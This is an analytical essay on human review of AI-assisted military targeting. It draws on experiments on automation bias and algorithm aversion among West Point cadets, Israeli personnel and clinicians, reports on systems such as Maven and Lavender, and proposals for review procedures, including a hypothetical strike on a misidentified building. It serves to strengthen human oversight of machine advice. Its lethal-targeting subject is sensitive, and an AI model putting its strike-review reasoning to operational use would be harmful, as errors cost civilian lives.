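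Even a fairly good checking program misses some errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the program flags 14 of them along with a tenth of the 980 sound ones. Only one in eight of its 112 warnings is right, so analysts may start to dismiss them. Six of the 888 targets without a warning are still wrong. The chance of a mistake in this group is about 0.7 percent, down from 2 percent, which is useful but not enough to clear a strike that could kill a hundred people.

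Correct warnings can also get lost. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not remove targets by itself, and The Yeshiva World reports that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst sees the warning and drops the target, the false record remains in the database, and another headquarters can retrieve it later. One person therefore has to be responsible for getting the database corrected and for telling every other staff that has the building on a list.

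## What experiments show about people judging machine advice

Reviewers who have checked the evidence behind a target still have to decide how much weight to give the software's recommendation. Two experiments published in 2026 tested how members of the military do this. In one, West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice from a machine. In the other, Israeli military personnel trusted a machine less than they trusted human officers. Both results are encouraging, but the participants worked in much easier conditions than the staff of a wartime headquarters.

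### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they had been right. They then completed ten test rounds, each with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five harder rounds, something could completely hide one of the features.

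After giving a first answer, the participant usually saw a message with advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The participant could then keep or change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

Kahn and colleagues based their main result on only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent).

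Cadets also responded to what the message said about testing, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it didn't. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it was reasonable, but the "well tested" adviser in the experiment was wrong just as often as the other one. A reviewer who responds the same way could be misled by a supplier's unverified assurance.

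### Why the paper gives two error rates

A regression later in the paper predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, about double the rates in the main count. The difference almost certainly comes from dividing similar numbers of errors by different totals.

Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible versions of a round included AI advice. The 236 cadets should therefore have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The main count has 516, so it must include rounds where the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake, whereas the regression covers only rounds with wrong advice.

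| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times the participant followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice, if half were wrong | 258 | 796 |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression's prediction | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The small remaining differences probably come from the regression's adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, and from missing answers to some of those questions.

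The higher figure is more useful for planning a review because it estimates how often a person accepts the machine's advice when that advice is wrong. For cadets, that is about one time in twelve. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent, and is based on about 20 mistakes.

Even 8.3 percent may understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the machine and had no reason to change their answer. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and civilians only 52 percent, when guessing would have given 50. If people did about as well in the easier test rounds, wrong advice changed the minds of roughly 11 percent of the cadets and 35 percent of the civilians who had started with the right answer.

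### How often people rejected right advice

Both groups did not follow correct advice in about 45 percent of the trials in the main count. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, but their figure probably overstates aversion considerably.

The paper counts 229 of the cadets' trials as rejections of right advice. If about 258 trials came with right advice, that is 89 percent of them. The cadets are unlikely to have distrusted the machine that often. Many had presumably identified the aircraft correctly before the advice arrived and kept their answer because the machine agreed with it. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

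The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians did, but it provides little evidence about which tendency is stronger.

Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A reviewer who distrusts the software may lose a target if it recommended a strike, or kill civilians if it warned about them. Participants in the aircraft test received both "friendly" and "enemy" advice, but the published error rates don't report them separately.

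### What may explain the cadets' lower error rate

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did and were more sceptical of it. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while civilians agreed by a wide margin.

The civilian data come from a 2022 survey experiment in which two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults in nine countries. In their 2024 paper, they reported a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than people with a lot. On this account, most cadets already knew enough about AI to be less prone to the bias.

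In the 2026 comparison, knowledge of AI, trust in it and practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The only predictor was being at West Point, where people were less likely to follow it. The academy's training may have had an effect that the questions didn't measure, or the academy may attract people who are harder to sway.

The three years between the surveys could matter too, because chatbots became common in that time. Kahn and colleagues point out that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of a participant's first answer, but familiarity with AI could affect whether they accept a machine's correction. The cadets were also volunteers. The course director invited 529, and fewer than half finished the survey, in return for a tiny amount of course credit.

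### Israeli personnel approving strikes

The other study came much closer to real targeting. In *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech, Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Yahli Shereshevsky reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

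Participants considered strikes in simulated scenarios, with intelligence from either AI software or human officers. One question in the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, written before the results, was whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient. Shereshevsky reports that participants were instead more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high.

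The researchers also tested explanations from the system, and the gap between human and machine advice disappeared when people received more detailed information. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, explanation also led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, describes the explanation as three points of source data for each strike.

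Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap, which makes the finding hard to apply. Suppose each experiment had about 1,000 participants, half with human advice and half with machine advice, and each person made one decision. If around half approved the strike, a gap of about six percentage points would have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. A headquarters would notice a gap of 30 points but hardly one of six.

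The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, the choice of reviewers may matter as well as the source of the advice.

### Distrusting a machine and checking it

Shereshevsky and his colleagues measured whether people treated the machine differently from a human officer, which doesn't show whether they noticed its mistakes. If participants approved 80 percent of strikes proposed by officers and 70 percent of those proposed by software, they would be averse to the software, but the software proposals they approved could still include every strike on a wrong target.

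The finding of no automation bias therefore means that participants trusted the machine no more than they trusted a person, though they may have trusted both too much. Without any advice from software, reviewers in the Belgrade case accepted coordinates that an officer had worked out by a poor method.

The extra caution about civilian harm should help review of the gravest strikes, where people seem least inclined to defer to the machine. But that caution presumably depends on the casualty estimate they see, which can be far too low when the file misidentifies the target.

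Explanations raised trust in the machine relative to human officers, which is an improvement only if the machine's advice deserves that trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can encourage misplaced trust. Three points of source data could also look like three independent confirmations when all of them come from one old record.

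Kahn and colleagues could count mistakes because every aircraft was either friendly or hostile, but their task was far simpler than judging a target package. *Black Box Warfare* used a realistic task, but its published findings cover approval and trust, not how many errors participants caught.

### The dispute over automation bias in Gaza

Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars keep predicting automation bias in targeting without evidence and overlook research on algorithm aversion. Dorsey and Bo, whose legal argument relies partly on reports from Gaza, warn that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight.

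The best-known of those reports come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises their testimony about Lavender, the system whose accuracy is disputed. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that an internal check found that about one in ten identifications were wrong. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and said he had "zero added value as a human".

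The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and says that appearing in it does not by itself make someone a lawful target. For Habsora, another of its systems, it says analysts must investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorised officer's approval. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they think the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

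That explanation helps reconcile the testimony with the experiment. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may be deferring to the machine or following an order to check quickly. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures requiring staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants can do harm even if no individual is biased. An experiment that lets each participant decide freely leaves out those procedures.

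Workload can have the same effect. If one officer had checked 37,000 names, the job would have taken about 206 hours at 20 seconds a name and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes a name. Nobody claims that every name got exactly 20 seconds, but the length of such a list and the deadline largely determine how much checking a staff can do, whatever its members think of AI.

Surveys of opinion don't resolve the dispute, because people who say they distrust a machine may still approve its advice at the end of a long shift. One such survey, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, measured US officers' trust in hypothetical AI-enhanced military technologies by asking each officer to judge nine randomised scenarios. The officers questioned the merits of working alongside such machines in a war with a major power.

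When one person considers a single strike with a high casualty estimate, the evidence better supports expecting algorithm aversion than deference to the machine. The evidence that operators rubber-stamp long lists is disputed testimony, and Shereshevsky's experiment doesn't refute it because his participants weren't reviewing long lists. He says that his is a single study with clear limits and that researchers should look for the conditions that favour each tendency.

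### When reliable systems weaken checking

One such condition is how often the machine is right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera in a medical informatics journal. Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Someone who checks 200 recommendations and finds nothing wrong will probably give less attention to the next one. The advice in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, so alert participants had frequent reminders to look at the picture. Officers using a good military system would have far fewer. If the system is right 98 percent of the time, we can't assume they would accept only 8.3 percent of its errors, as participants did in the test.

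To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an old system gets 100 of every 1,000 targets wrong, and reviewers accept 20 percent of those errors. A newer system gets only 20 wrong, but reviewers have come to trust it.

| | Wrong recommendations | Share accepted | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| New system, with reviewers less alert | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| New system, with no effective checking | 20 | 100% | 20 |

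In the second row, the machine makes 80 percent fewer errors, but wrong strikes fall by only 40 percent. In the last row, the better machine brings no benefit because the reviewers no longer catch any errors. A more accurate system is still usually worth having, but a commander can't predict the number of wrong strikes from its accuracy rate alone, since reviewers may be catching a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

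### Whether the user can check the advice

The cadets probably did well largely because they could check the advice. In the easier rounds, all the evidence was on the screen beside a guide to the three features, and ten seconds may be enough to compare a wing tip with a drawing. Finding out whether a man belongs to an armed group or whether a barracks has become a clinic takes longer, so the time spent on a review means little unless we know how long a proper check would take.

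Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their error counts because a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to verify. This was sensible for measuring bias, but the excluded rounds look more like a target package with missing evidence. A person who can't check a recommendation has to accept or reject it largely on trust, so both tendencies could be stronger in those cases.

Expected civilian deaths made the Israeli participants more cautious about the machine. In Kabul, commanders also feared what would happen if they didn't strike, and that fear pushed them to act. An experiment that raises only the expected harm from a strike could miss this pressure.

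### Situations the experiments leave out

The aircraft test can't show whether people miss a problem when the machine doesn't flag it, because participants could revise their answers only if they received advice. *Black Box Warfare* also examined how participants reacted to information they were shown. Neither experiment therefore covers what analysts overlook outside Maven's boxes.

The experiments also leave out the effect of ranking targets. US forces used Claude and Maven to prioritise targets in Iran and Venezuela, according to Georgia Tech (2026). A ranking can influence staff without persuading them that a particular target is valid, because they may examine the top of the list carefully and run out of time for the rest.

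Participants in the aircraft test worked alone, and the published accounts of *Black Box Warfare* describe individual decisions. In a headquarters, a commander often sees the software's recommendation after an analyst has endorsed it. That endorsement could make the commander less inclined to question the recommendation, or a sceptical analyst could stop an error before it reaches the commander. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams and studies of more experienced officers.

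The evidence also doesn't cover fatigue. The cadets completed ten test rounds, and the whole survey took them a median of 12 minutes. One person working through 400 targets in a 12-hour shift would have 108 seconds for each if they took no breaks. Nobody has shown that this person would take as much care over the 400th target as the cadets took over ten aircraft.

Neither experiment put senior commanders under time pressure and then gave them a correct warning from the software, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

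## Arranging the review so that the machine's advice does not settle it

A headquarters can more easily control what its officers see, and in what order, than how much they trust software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so these choices could make a difference. The trials discussed here mostly used medical staff or paid online participants. Their numbers probably won't carry over to a targeting staff, but the trials give some idea of which arrangements help and what drawbacks they have.

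### Judging before seeing the recommendation

To avoid anchoring on the software's recommendation, a reviewer would read the evidence and write down what the target appears to be before seeing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that shows how strong anchoring can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

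*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that radiologists who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, even when it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They did not take longer over the task.

Having reviewers make a judgment before they see the machine's advice can do harm when the machine is better than they are. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians scored 75 percent without AI, 85 percent when they saw its opinion first and 82 percent when they saw it second. Chance could explain the difference between the last two scores, but on final diagnoses and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better. The AI alone scored 87 percent. Targeting may be different, since analysts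 identified objects correctly far more often than Maven did in Pentagon data cited by Military Times.

Confidence in a first answer can also contribute to algorithm aversion. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which 27 people initially disagreed with the AI. People who were more confident at the start switched less often, with an odds ratio of 0.58 for each one-unit rise in confidence. At that ratio, a one-unit rise would lower an even chance of switching to about 37 percent. Reviewers could therefore record what evidence would change their minds, and then use that evidence to explain any disagreement with the software.

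A reviewer who receives a target package knows that a person or program has already proposed the site. To get an independent first judgement, staff could give the reviewer the evidence on several nearby buildings without marking the one the software chose.

### A trial of cognitive forcing

Judging first is one form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several forms on 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

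Each participant worked under two of several arrangements. In the simple ones, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence. In the forcing ones, participants either decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

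| | No AI | Simple explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is a rough calculation from the rows above it. For cognitive forcing, it is (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67.

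Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, perhaps because participants may have lost about five points on the questions where the AI was right, though a gap that small could be chance. Forcing could still be worthwhile for a high-consequence strike, since a missed error usually does far more harm than a postponed attack.

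Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so their trial is not evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. The designs helped more among people who enjoy hard thinking, whose rate of fully correct answers to the questions the AI got wrong rose from 2 to 11 percent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance.

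Participants found the forcing designs more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load, worsen their performance and reduce their trust. Officers who find a step pointless will also look for ways around it, which is a good reason to reserve these designs for the gravest strikes.

### The triage trap

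Having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's advice can't help if the software has already left the right answer out of the file. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports special operations, names this problem. With ordinary automation bias, a commander might see five buildings and pick the wrong one because the software ranks it first. In the triage trap, the software has dropped four of the buildings, and the commander can only approve or reject the one that remains.

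Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system watching a hotel's cameras failed to recognise a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise, and moved that camera's footage down its list. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the video and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert acknowledges that the story is only an illustration, but the analyst succeeded because the raw footage was still available. Reviewers need the same access to what the software set aside.

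Seniority may not help reviewers much in catching what the software missed. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, including the mammogram experiment. In that experiment, experienced radiologists were less likely to accept a wrongly raised risk category, but errors of omission were similar at every level of experience. Having someone examine a sample of the sites and reports that the software filtered out would be a sensible precaution.

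Talbert wants doctrine to define when software must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or the uncertainty in its output. For a full review, the package could include other targets that serve the same purpose and other explanations of the same evidence. It should also present not striking as a real option. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that military personnel typically favour action over inaction when time is short. The staff should describe what the enemy could do in the following week without the strike, and how else to prevent it, because a box marked "do not strike" is easy to skip.

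Asking for rival explanations can become a formality if the software adds two weak ones that make its main explanation look stronger. It can also encourage algorithm aversion, because an imaginative reviewer can find an innocent explanation for almost any lorry. Each rival should therefore come with an observation that would distinguish it from the main explanation. If nobody can think of such an observation, the rival shouldn't delay the strike for long.

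### Explanations, confidence scores and dates

After recording a first judgement, the reviewer sees the recommendation and the reasons for it. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Poorly pitched explanations can also create misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced people.

In one mammogram study, heatmaps marked the parts of an image that influenced the AI's assessment. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to lead to over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Maven's yellow boxes could have the same effect.

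Written explanations have a mixed record. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to people's accuracy, or to how often they wrongly accepted or rejected an AI's predictions about income and reoffending. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people less likely to reject correct advice. When participants saw only the AI's verdict, tutors erred on 20.6 percent of the questions it had right, and online participants on 13.4 percent. When they also saw its reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Explanations may therefore do more to reduce algorithm aversion (rejecting advice that is right) than automation bias (accepting advice that is wrong).

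*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research that helps explain these results. Explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. If the machine identifies a building as a depot, a link that opens the dated photograph behind each claim makes checking easier in a way that a fluent paragraph of reasons does not.

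Confidence scores look somewhat more promising. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people rely on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But a reviewer can anchor on a score too, so Talbert would reveal it only after the analyst has recorded a judgement. He would still show the recommendation from the start, which makes this a weaker safeguard than having the analyst judge without any advice. The display should also state what the score refers to. "93 percent" may be the software's confidence that the vehicles are lorries, while the reviewer takes it as confidence that the building is a depot. The dates of the underlying observations should appear next to the score, because a program can assign high confidence to a ten-year-old record.

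Too many warnings about uncertainty could lead reviewers to discount good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a conference talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on a study of 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78 percent of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but AI assistance did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. It helped most when the doctor was unsure and the AI was confident. Rajpurkar therefore suggests showing AI assistance only to doctors who are unsure.

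That rule would be dangerous for strikes, because the people who approved the Kabul strike were confident and wrong. A headquarters can withhold advice to strike until the reviewer has made a first judgement, but any warning that the target may be a school should appear before approval, however sure the reviewer feels.

### Reasons for approval as well as refusal

If officers must write a memo to refuse a strike but need only click to approve one, they will probably refuse less often. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar difference in effort with 2,784 online participants, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra step made fewer corrections and missed more errors, though they also rejected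 fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

Talbert objects to interfaces that take five clicks to question a target and one to approve it. He proposes that whoever authorises a strike should first state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment. Refusing a strike should also require a sentence. The case for requiring equal effort is inferred from the result of Beck and colleagues, who tested extra work only for rejections. If approval took much more effort than refusal, reviewers could become biased towards refusing and reject sound targets.

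What the sentence is about matters more than who signs it. Romeo and Conti describe a study of personnel selection in which telling people about possible AI errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Beck and colleagues offered bonus payments, which didn't help either. An officer who has to name the observation that identifies a building has a reason to look for it. The usual way to defeat this safeguard would be to paste in the software's summary, so the form should ask for something the summary doesn't contain, such as the weakest point in the evidence.

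Even attentive people miss some kinds of error. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught 82 percent of mistyped figures but only 31 percent of the errors they had to understand the task's rules to catch. A targeting staff might spot a wrong digit in a coordinate much more easily than they would notice that a factory doesn't meet the legal definition of a military objective.

### Someone to argue against the strike

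By this stage, several people may have agreed on the target, and each agreement makes the next objection harder to raise. Giving one person the job of arguing against the strike means nobody has to volunteer for it. Asking reviewers to question their own conclusions may not be enough. In *Engaging with AI*, people given reflective questions were prompted to think about the AI's suggestions but still tended to follow wrong ones.

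*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. To have that knowledge and power, the dissenter should see the original evidence, not only the finished slides, and be able to hold the strike until someone answers a specific question.

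Officers can learn to ignore a colleague whose job is to oppose every strike. Rotating the role would help, as would letting the dissenter admit when the evidence is sound. A persuasive dissenter could also talk the commander out of a good strike. When the software has warned against an attack that the officers want to make, the dissenter should argue for heeding the warning. This guards against algorithm aversion and could have helped the crew of the Vincennes.

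### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict

A second reviewer who knows that a respected colleague has approved the target may look mainly for reasons to agree. Hiding that verdict makes the second judgement more independent.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave second opinions on scans from 220 women, after either an AI or another radiologist had read them. The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a person. They could see the first reader's marks, so the study doesn't test blind review. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that an analyst's signature can make the next reviewer less likely to overturn a machine's mistake, because the reviewer then treats the recommendation as a colleague's opinion.

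The second review should also happen automatically, because the radiologists in *Who Goes First?* were less likely to consult a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. US practice already tends to separate the analyst who finds a target from the commander who authorises the attack. Talbert wants to preserve that separation where there are enough people, though he admits that it takes staff and time.

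The earlier calculation of when review pays shows the trade-off. It assumed that one reviewer finds 60 percent of wrong targets and rejects 5 percent of sound ones. If two reviewers work independently and either can stop the strike, together they find

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, or 84 percent of the wrong targets,

and reject

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or nearly 10 percent of the sound ones.

Adding a second reviewer raises the net benefit per strike from 6.55 to about 9 points, before counting that reviewer's labour, if the other values stay the same and both reviewers work at the same time. The gain is smaller if the two tend to miss the same errors, as reviewers who share a database do. When they disagree, they should look for the fact they disagree about, since letting either one veto the strike would reject more sound targets than necessary.

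### Protecting the people who object

In the Belgrade case, an intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues, but the mission went ahead. A better interface would not have changed that. Talbert argues that no interface can preserve people's judgement if their institution punishes them for exercising it. He considers career risk and the way commanders assess their staff as powerful an influence as software design.

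A full review could protect reviewers who object by pausing the strike when they raise a specific objection to the evidence and sending that objection to someone outside their chain of command. The approval authority would then answer the objection in writing. Commanders shouldn't assess reviewers by the number of targets they approve, and a reviewer's next posting shouldn't depend on the officer whose strike they delayed.

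Reviewers also need a workload that leaves them time to object. In the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating.

An objection can still be wrong. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Launching a jet is a much better-defined problem than identifying a target, but the example is a reason not to assume that human intervention always improves the result. The same protection should therefore cover an analyst who says that the machine is right and the senior officers are wrong.

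### A target package with a planted error

Suppose the software identifies a building in an industrial estate as a workshop for attack drones and proposes striking it at night. The building is a fish-packing plant where sixty people work at night. The real workshop is 200 metres away. The lorries that deliver its engines park overnight behind the plant, and the software has merged the two buildings into one record at the plant's address. The file contains recent satellite images, the lorries' tracks and the transcript of a call in which a driver mentions that he unloads before he parks.

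The first reviewer gets this evidence and images of several buildings on the estate, but not the recommendation. The driver's remark is the best clue, because lorries that have already unloaded must have delivered the engines somewhere else. A reviewer who misses it will see the lorries behind the plant every night, record the plant as the workshop, and feel reassured when the software's recommendation matches.

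Next, the package should show other possible locations. The software may not be able to list any, because its records now contain only one building. A person who replays the lorries' tracks would see that the lorries stop at another building for half an hour before they park.

The 93 percent confidence score on the display is for the identification of the engine lorries, but a careless reviewer will apply it to the building. The image dates don't help, because every image is less than a week old and the error has nothing to do with age.

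Suppose the software identifies a building as an assembly site, and the reviewer has to write a reason for approving the strike. An honest reason would be "the engine lorries stay here every night", which shows that the file contains evidence of parking but none of assembly. An officer who copies the software's summary instead won't notice the gap.

The officer who argues against the strike could ask why a drone workshop has large refrigeration units on its roof. If that officer concentrates on the risk of retaliation instead, no one checks what the building is. If both reviewers read the same summary, the second could easily repeat the first one's mistake, but a second reviewer who starts from the raw tracks might mark the other building. If the two reviewers name different buildings in their sealed verdicts, that would be a clear reason to stop.

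There may also be a junior analyst who listened to the call and remembers what the driver said. If the commander wants the strike tonight, the safety of the plant's workers may depend on whether that analyst can pause it.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias, which helps in deciding which step of the review to strengthen. In the weak form, people follow the machine without checking readily available contrary evidence, as when a reviewer never opens the transcript. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Judging first and linking each claim to its source should help with the weak form. If a reviewer has read the driver's remark and still approves the strike, someone else needs to demand that the reviewer answer it.

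Suppose instead that the software had named the real workshop. A reviewer who had confidently picked the plant might refuse to switch, and the dissenter could truthfully say that nobody has ever photographed a drone in the workshop's yard. The staff could then reject a sound target because of a series of reasonable doubts. Since neither building can move, they could watch where the lorries unload for one more night, which would probably settle the matter in both versions of the case.

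## Keeping review deliberate when time is short

In the drone workshop case, the staff had time to watch the lorries for another night. Often a staff doesn't have that time, or believes it doesn't. How much can be done about that depends mainly on whether the deadline comes from the target or from the attacker's own plan.

### Deadlines set by the target and by the plan

Some targets leave very little time for review because they can move before it is finished. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes how US intelligence gave Ukraine the position of what it believed was a Russian mobile missile launcher, which Ukrainian forces hit 18 minutes later.

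Other deadlines come from the attacker's plan, such as the order for the huge opening assault on Iran. A government that chooses the date and size of an attack can change either. Gary Corn, the former Joint Chiefs lawyer, told Lyngaas that the issue is "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors".

A staff can tell the two kinds of pressure apart by asking what it would lose by striking the target a day later. If the target is a launcher that would be gone by then, the staff has to prepare before it appears and accept that some launchers will escape. If the campaign would only miss its first-day total, commanders can shorten the target list, add reviewers or postpone the strike.

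A fixed site can also have a real deadline, for example when missiles are about to leave a warehouse. In that case the staff should have evidence of the move, because almost any building could in theory be empty tomorrow.

### What hurry does to checking

When people are short of time, a machine's advice can help them more, but its mistakes can also be harder to resist. For *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 online participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants said whether the photographs showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's verdict, and could then change their answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

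The system's help improved accuracy at all three speeds, and most at the shortest viewing times. But people using it still did worse on average than the system alone, and their accuracy fell when it was wrong. The faces disappeared before the system's verdict appeared, so participants couldn't look again. A reviewer who can reopen the images should be better able to catch a mistake. Each participant also saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, and a first version of the experiment found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

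Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first, then with an AI's estimates two weeks later, with a time limit on half of the images each time. They dropped a correct judgement because of wrong advice about 7 percent of the time. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI's estimate.

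If the 7 percent refers to all 560 assisted estimates, it represents about 39 errors, too few to rule out a moderate increase under time pressure. The change in the size of the errors may matter more for targeting. One measure that Rosbach and colleagues describe shows how far people move towards advice:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

A reliance score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Suppose a reviewer expects 30 civilian deaths and the software predicts 10. An unhurried reviewer might settle on 20, a reliance of 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. If the same reviewer settles on 15 when rushed, reliance rises to 15 ÷ (5 + 15) = 0.75. If senior approval is required above a cutoff of 18 deaths, the strike would need it at the estimate of 20 but not at 15, although the reviewer never simply accepted the software's number.

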